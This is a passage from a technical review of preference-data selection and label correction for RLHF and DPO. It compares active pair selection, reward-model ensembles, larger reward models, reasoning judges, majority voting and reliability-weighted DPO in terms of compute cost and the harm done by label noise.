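These findings can be consistent with InfoMax's poor results. Asghari and colleagues trained a reward model on the labels, then used its scores to train the policy. A reward model can learn something useful from a pair of mediocre responses, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the pair. When Melikidze and colleagues used InfoMax to choose pairs for training reward models, it did slightly better than random selection on three of the four prompt collections they tried.

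Choosing pairs with large gaps helps less when all the candidates come from one policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used no ensemble. They selected the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs with the largest gaps in DPO's implied reward. Across several policies and judges, win rates were no better than with random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With one 2-billion-parameter policy, however, selection prevented the severe loss of general ability seen in some random runs.

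The range of quality among the candidate responses may explain the difference. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, the policy performed much worse. When they used the five largest and five smallest models, it performed about as well as with all 30.

### When fewer labels pay for the ensemble

Selection saves labels but requires more responses. Suppose random selection needs N labels and an ensemble needs N/6, choosing from 30 responses per prompt. Let ℓ be the cost of a label, g the cost of generating a response and e the cost of scoring it with the ensemble. The totals are

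random: N(ℓ + 2g)

ensemble: (N/6)(ℓ + 30g + 30e)

The ensemble is cheaper if ℓ is greater than 3.6g + 6e, so a label has to cost more than generating about four responses. If selection saves only a third of the labels, as it did for reward models, the threshold rises to 54g + 60e.

Human labels usually cost far more than the compute used to select pairs, but an AI judge's labels may not. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all the responses took 600 GPU hours, judging them took another 600, and training and running the ensemble took 32. If compute scales with the number of responses and prompts, generating and judging 60,000 random pairs would take about 80 GPU hours, while selecting 10,000 pairs would take about 112. With an AI judge, the smaller dataset therefore takes more compute, although it trains a better policy.

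With human annotators there is no judge to run, so random selection would take about 40 GPU hours and selection with the ensemble about 105. The extra 65 GPU hours would save 50,000 labels, or about 4,200 hours of work at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume for summaries. The saving is smaller when comparisons are quick. Christiano and colleagues estimate that one Atari game cost about $36 for labelling (5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage) and about $25 for computing.

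These estimates don't count the many preference labels that the frozen reward model was already trained on, and a developer working in a new language or a specialist field may have no such model to start from. They also leave out the time annotators would spend waiting for the ensemble to retrain. It would retrain after every 64 labels, or about 156 times for 10,000 pairs, unless the developer used much larger batches.

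### Near-ties and contested pairs

The variance rule can select near-ties, even though well-trained models should all predict about 50% on them, because the models' scores also vary for reasons unrelated to missing data, such as the order of the training examples. This variation changes the predicted probability most on near-ties and very little on clear pairs. The standard deviation of the predicted probability is roughly the standard deviation of the score gap times the slope of the sigmoid, which is steepest at 50%.

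Three pairs from the dialogue dataset that Wang and colleagues corrected show the effect. The gap on the running-routine pair had a mean near zero, where the slope is 0.25, and a standard deviation of 0.22, so the probability varies by about 0.055. The study-advice pair had a larger standard deviation, 0.75, but the slope at its mean gap of −5.86 is only 0.003, so the probability varies by about 0.002. It varies even less on the address pair. The variance rule would therefore choose the running-routine pair, the only one of the three without a clearly better response.

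When similar responses get conflicting labels, a reward model can learn that they are about equally good. DPO lacks this protection when each pair has only one label. DRTS and DeltaUCB largely avoid the problem by selecting responses of very different quality.

Pairs that people disagree about are harder to avoid, because reward models can all make the same confident prediction about them. A developer who pays for fewer labels could spend some of the saving on a second annotator for each selected pair. The developer could also make the comparisons easier. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) applies the variance rule to imagined outcomes in tasks such as insulin dosing, and considers only pairs that differ in at most two features.

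### Designing the comparisons statistically

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, select pairs without an ensemble. Their method chooses the whole batch before anyone labels a pair, so annotators never have to wait for a model to retrain. They prove that after n labels, the shortfall of a DPO policy from the best possible one is at most a constant times

tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n

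The matrix Σ measures how much evidence the selected pairs contain about each direction in which the policy's parameters could change. The matrix I measures how much an error in each direction would harm the policy, and tr is the trace, the sum of the product's diagonal entries. A lower bound of the same form applies to any training method, so it is sensible to choose pairs that make the trace small.

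Suppose there are two features, and errors in the first matter four times as much as errors in the second. Each pair differs by 1 in only one feature, and a share q of the labels goes to pairs that differ in the first. The trace is then 4/q + 1/(1 − q). An even split gives 10, while the best choice, q = 2/3, gives 9, so it achieves the same bound with 10% fewer labels.

The best policy is unknown before training, so the method calculates both matrices from the starting model. This works well if the best policy is not far from that model. In simulations that matched the theory's assumptions, the method's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier design method, and 58% to 61% smaller than with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, which selects pairs using the current policy's implied rewards.

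The evidence from real preference data is weaker. Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on them. GPT-4.1 preferred its responses more often than those of a policy trained on the same number of pairs from the start of the file. HH-RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If the file keeps them in separate blocks, the pairs at the start have a different mix from the whole dataset, and part of the improvement could come from a more balanced sample, which random selection would also provide.

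## Other ways to spend the same compute

Correcting a dataset with ten reward models takes about fourteen times as much compute as training one reward model on the original labels. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong labels do and how else the compute could be used.

### What wrong labels cost a reward model

To measure the harm from label errors, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They conclude that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are reversed, but their own figures are less reassuring. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of labels reversed, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

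| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. Suppose a model's peak accuracy is 70%, which is 20 points above chance. At 95% of that peak, it scores 66.5% and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. At 78.9%, it scores 55% and has lost about three quarters of that advantage.

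Small amounts of label noise have little effect on reward-model accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a share P of people prefer response A, and a share p of labels are then reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

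½ + (1 − 2p)(P − ½)

which stays on the same side of one half as P whenever p is below one half. If 90% of people prefer A and 30% of labels are reversed, 66% of labels still favour A. A reward model with enough data would still rank A first, but with a score gap of 0.66 instead of 2.2.

With limited data, the weaker signal does reduce accuracy. For pairs that divide people fairly evenly, n labels with a fraction p reversed at random carry about as much information as (1 − 2p)²n correct ones. Reversing 10% of labels is like discarding 36% of the dataset, and reversing 30% is like discarding 84%. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that doubling a summarisation dataset adds 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, reversing 10% of labels should lower accuracy by 0.7 points, which is close to Wu's 0.9, and reversing 30% should lower it by about 3.

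The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what perfect correction could achieve. If 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, correcting them all is like having four times as many labels of the original quality. That adds a little over 2 points by the summarisation estimate.

More data doesn't correct systematic errors. If 60% of annotators are fooled by fake links, more labels from the same annotators only increase the reward model's confidence in the mistake.

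Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and systematic label errors in simulations where they knew the true preferences. They fitted a linear model and measured the angle between the preference direction it learned and the true one. The angle averaged 0.15 with correct labels, 0.38 with random flips, and 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality.

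Since ensembles mostly catch isolated slips, they correct the errors that do the least harm.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay the same when the gap between the scores changes. In Wu's experiments, the smaller model's average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

Smaller scores are not necessarily worse. Halving every score leaves the best-of-n choice unchanged, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, which developers tune anyway. Label noise can also bring predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, the average difference between the two fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

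Uneven changes are more worrying. Swapping 10% of labels changed which response Wu's models scored higher on 11% of pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between training runs, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that T5 reward models with the same pretraining and the same labels disagreed on about 14% of pairs of new responses.

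The effect of length is clearer evidence of damage. When Wu swapped half of the original labels, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Labels swapped at that rate carry no information, so the models relied more on length. A policy trained against such scores would learn to write longer answers.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and scored the picks with a model trained on the unswapped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, although the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of responses. Accuracy had also fallen to chance at 50% corruption, so it would have revealed the problem there, but it would have been a poor warning in the milder cases.

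Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is hard to explain, because a GPT-4 check of the same dataset suggests the opposite. GPT-4 agreed with over 95% of labels on the clearest pairs but only about 54% on pairs with gaps near zero, so swapping the near-zero labels should change little. Until this conflict is explained, Wu's result is a weak reason to spend extra compute on near-ties.

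### One larger reward model

A model five times as large takes about as much compute to train and run as five models of the original size. The T5-XXL reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues used as a judge was much more accurate on validation pairs than the smaller models they combined in ensembles. The public T5-XXL has about 11 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Parameters | Summaries | Dialogue | Factual consistency |
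|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 220 million | 65.8% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 69.3% | 68.5% | 88.3% |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 71.4% | 69.2% | 91.3% |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 79.5% | 71.5% | 92.9% |

Five XL models have 15 billion parameters in total, so the XXL model takes about a quarter less compute. Size probably explains only part of its 8.1-point lead on summaries. Each model in the table has three and a half to four times as many parameters as the one above it, yet the first two increases added only 3.5 and 2.1 points on summaries. The team pretrained the three smaller sizes itself but started the XXL model from Google's public checkpoint, and the different pretraining may account for much of the lead.

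A fair test would also use the accuracy of the five XL models' average score, not the average accuracy of single XL models. If score gaps and true preferences follow a normal distribution, the agreement rates in the T5 study imply that averaging five XL models should raise accuracy on summaries from 71.4% to about 72.5% when they share their pretraining, and to about 74% when they don't. Both figures are well below the XXL model's 79.5%. But if the XXL model had continued the trend of the smaller sizes, it would have scored around 73%, and either it or the ensemble could have been more accurate.

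Larger models are not reliably more robust to wrong labels. Halving the score gap took twice as much label swapping for Wu's larger model as for the smaller one. But in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more accuracy on HH-RLHF than any smaller model, while its chat version lost the least. A large model used to relabel its own training data also has the memorisation problem that affects ensembles, perhaps more severely, because larger networks can memorise more.

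### One strong judge

A judge that has never trained on the suspect labels avoids memorising them. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains language models to write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. Training uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for picking the correct response and −1 otherwise, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

The researchers had three judges label responses to the same 80,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. The policy scored 18.3 on Arena-Hard before this training.

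| Judge | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench | Policy's Arena-Hard score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 51.9 | 48.9 to 54.8 |
| Reasoning judge, 7 billion | 82.2% | 53.8 | 52.1 to 55.7 |
| Reasoning judge, 32 billion | 91.2% | 55.4 | 52.8 to 58.1 |

The three intervals overlap, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain, but the choice of judge mattered little. The larger reasoning judge was 9 points more accurate than the smaller one on RewardBench, yet its policy scored only 1.6 points higher. The least accurate of the three judges did not produce the worst policy. If improvements of this size in the labeller barely change the policy, the effect of the one or two points of accuracy that an ensemble might add would be hard to detect.

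The benefit of reasoning depends on the kind of pair. The researchers also trained judges on the same data to answer without reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 79.5% to 90.0% but lowered it on safety questions from 85.5% to 80.7%. An ordinary 27-billion-parameter reward model, which writes no reasoning, scored 94.3% on RewardBench overall, beating both reasoning judges. But on pairs of answers to maths problems, an earlier version of that reward model was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the larger reasoning judge. This may be because a judge can use written reasoning to check a calculation but may have nothing to check when one answer is merely friendlier than another.

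### Repeated votes from one model

Because a reasoning judge samples its text at random, it can reach different verdicts on the same pair. Taking the majority of 16 verdicts raised the smaller judge's RewardBench accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8% and the larger one's from 91.2% to 91.9%. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, the gains were 3.0 and 1.4 points.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such gains run out. Suppose there are two possible answers and each vote is right with probability ρ. If ρ = 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time with five votes and 79% with 15. If ρ = 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time with five votes and 21% with 15. As the number of votes m grows, the majority settles on the model's usual answer, with a chance of missing it of at most

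exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Taking more votes from the same network removes the randomness of sampling, but if the network usually gets a comparison wrong, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. In the variance formula for ensembles, every vote shares all of the network's fixed errors, so adding votes does not reduce them.

The paper studies models that train on their own majority answers to reasoning questions, which is more dangerous than having a fixed judge label a dataset once. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 competition maths problems that it could almost never solve. Its sampled answers became nearly unanimous, which would have looked like progress to a developer watching only the agreement rate, but its majority answers stayed almost always wrong and its accuracy fell to zero.

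Voting across different methods can also fail. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tests a scoring method that works backwards from a response to the instruction that might have produced it. Across 13 small language models, this method averaged 34.5% on RewardBench 2. A majority vote between this method and three ways of asking the same model for a direct judgement averaged 20.4%. The three direct judgements were unreliable at this size and could outvote the better method. The researchers suggest that voting may work with larger models, whose direct judgements are more competitive.

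### Down-weighting pairs during training

A developer who trains a policy with DPO can look for suspect labels during that training. The method of Luo and colleagues gives each pair a weight w, which stands for the probability that the label reports the true preference. With h as the policy's implied score gap, the loss is

loss = −log[wσ(h) + (1 − w)σ(−h)]

plus a penalty for lowering w. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ gives the pair no influence, and 0 reverses the label. Training proceeds as follows.

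1. Start with ordinary DPO, with every weight at 1.
2. Compute each pair's implied gap and divide it by the typical spread of the gaps.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the policy agrees with the label or opposes it only mildly. In the language-model experiments, the cut-off was 0.85 units of spread.
4. Lower the weights of the other pairs, continue training, and repeat from the second step.

Suppose the spread is 1 and the policy's gap is −2, against the label. The new weight is then about 0.66 on the first update. Ordinary DPO would update the policy on this pair with strength 0.88. The new weight reduces that to 0.09, while a soft label of 0.66 would reduce it only to 0.54. The new weight has a larger effect because the logarithm is taken after mixing the two probabilities, which greatly reduces the influence of a label that the policy strongly contradicts.

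The update computes one short formula per pair, so it adds almost no compute to DPO. Luo and colleagues tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, reversing up to 30% of the labels. The table gives each policy's win rate against a DPO policy trained on the original labels, averaged over three runs.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
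|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Loss corrected for the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Random errors matter more here than they did for reward-model accuracy, because DPO fits each label separately. Both the reliability weights and PLC-DPO prevented the decline. PLC-DPO is an earlier method that mixes the losses for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie according to the policy's implied gap.

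Yet neither method seems to work mainly by finding the flipped labels. The reliability weights flagged only 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the others, and at most half of the flags were right. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels. Errors already in UltraFeedback may explain part of this, but the methods may also help by keeping the policy from fitting difficult pairs too closely. Both methods slightly lowered accuracy on correctly labelled preferences while improving the win rate, so accuracy would again have been misleading.

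The simulations suggest a similar limit. With random flips, the weights reduced the total error in the estimated preferences from 0.632 to 0.381, but reduced the angle from the true direction only from 0.383 to 0.378. They mostly improved the size of the scores and hardly improved their ordering. With flips that depended on an irrelevant feature, the total error fell less, from 0.666 to 0.526.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to ensembles. Even someone who knew the true score gap d of a pair could not always tell from a single label whether it had been flipped, because people sometimes sincerely choose the less popular response. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

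1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers the lower-reward response is 12% for a reward gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5. Finding every wrong label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of roughly log n, or 12 for 160,000 pairs. The clearest example in the ten-model study of HH-RLHF had a mean gap of about 9, so no number of reward models could identify every wrong label in that dataset. Resolving the remaining uncertainty requires a second human label.

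### Filtering by agreement at scale

The largest curation project of this kind is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which began with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators with access to search engines and other tools helped build a set of about a million pairs. The second stage was automatic. One filter kept pairs whose labels agreed with the best reward model so far and sent the rest to a group of language models. Another kept a pair only if its label agreed with a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, and with either the language models or the best reward model.

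To test the filters, the team asked people to judge samples of the pairs that each one kept or flipped.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model built on Llama, 8 billion | 69% | 57% |
| Older model built on Gemma, 27 billion | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
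| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

Requiring the two older models to agree worked no better than using the Gemma model alone, even though they came from different model families. With 60% of flips correct, every 100 flips add a net 20 correct labels, compared with 76 for the gold model alone. Training one model on better labels therefore helped far more than requiring a second model, trained on ordinary labels, to agree. Adding the best model to the gold model, however, raised the net gain to 84.

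The team also repeated the first stage without human guidance, using only the best reward model and the language models. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the filtered data averaged 74.2 across the benchmarks, compared with 79.0 for the guided version and 72.2 for unfiltered data. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels flipped raised the guided score to 83.0 but the unguided one only to 74.5, because flipping helps little unless the filter is accurate.

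The benefit of human annotation also varied with the information and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points. Those who also had guidelines for each pair and tools for checking facts and code improved it by 3.2 points.

Good labels made up for a large difference in model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated data averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The team's best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 88.6, higher than the 86.0 of a combined panel of the language models used for annotation, although the panel did better on the two benchmarks that focus on correctness.

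Other curation projects offer less evidence about agreement. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) samples responses from the policy itself and keeps only examples on which several evaluators agree. Its results support this filter on general instructions but are mixed with Llama, and it describes the curation as expensive. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) assesses preference datasets with a single reward model, and justifies this by showing that other reward models produce similarly shaped distributions of score gaps. Two models can produce the same distribution while disagreeing about which pairs belong at the bottom, so this check does not show that one model is enough to decide which labels to flip.

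### Comparisons at equal compute

The next table gives estimates of the extra compute needed to relabel a dataset of 160,000 pairs, each 1,000 tokens long. One unit is the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the dataset once. The reasoning judge reads each pair once and writes 1,000 tokens per vote.

| Way of checking the labels | Extra compute |
|---|---|
| Reliability weights during DPO | Almost none |
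| One public 8-billion-parameter reward model | 0.4 |
| One public 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge | 3 |
| Five 7-billion-parameter reward models | 6.7 |
| One 35-billion-parameter reward model | 6.7 |
| Ten 7-billion-parameter reward models | 13 |
| The reasoning judge with 16 votes | 26 |

The public models take so little compute because others have already trained them. They may also have been trained on this dataset, in which case they could have memorised some of its mistakes. The reasoning judge will take longer to run than its row in the table suggests, because it generates text.

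No published experiment appears to compare an ensemble with either one larger reward model or a strong judge at equal compute for relabelling preference data. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) has a suitable design, because one stage of its experiments varies the reward system while holding the policy and total compute fixed. However, its reward systems supply rewards during reinforcement learning and do not correct a dataset. Another starting point is the benchmark in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which tests 13 methods of cleaning preference data under the same protocol on several datasets, models and training algorithms.

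The missing experiment would not need much compute. A developer could train five 7-billion-parameter models and one 35-billion-parameter model on half of a dataset, then use the ensemble, the larger model and a public judge to each flip the same number of labels in the other half. Several people would then need to check a sample of the flips on which the three disagreed.
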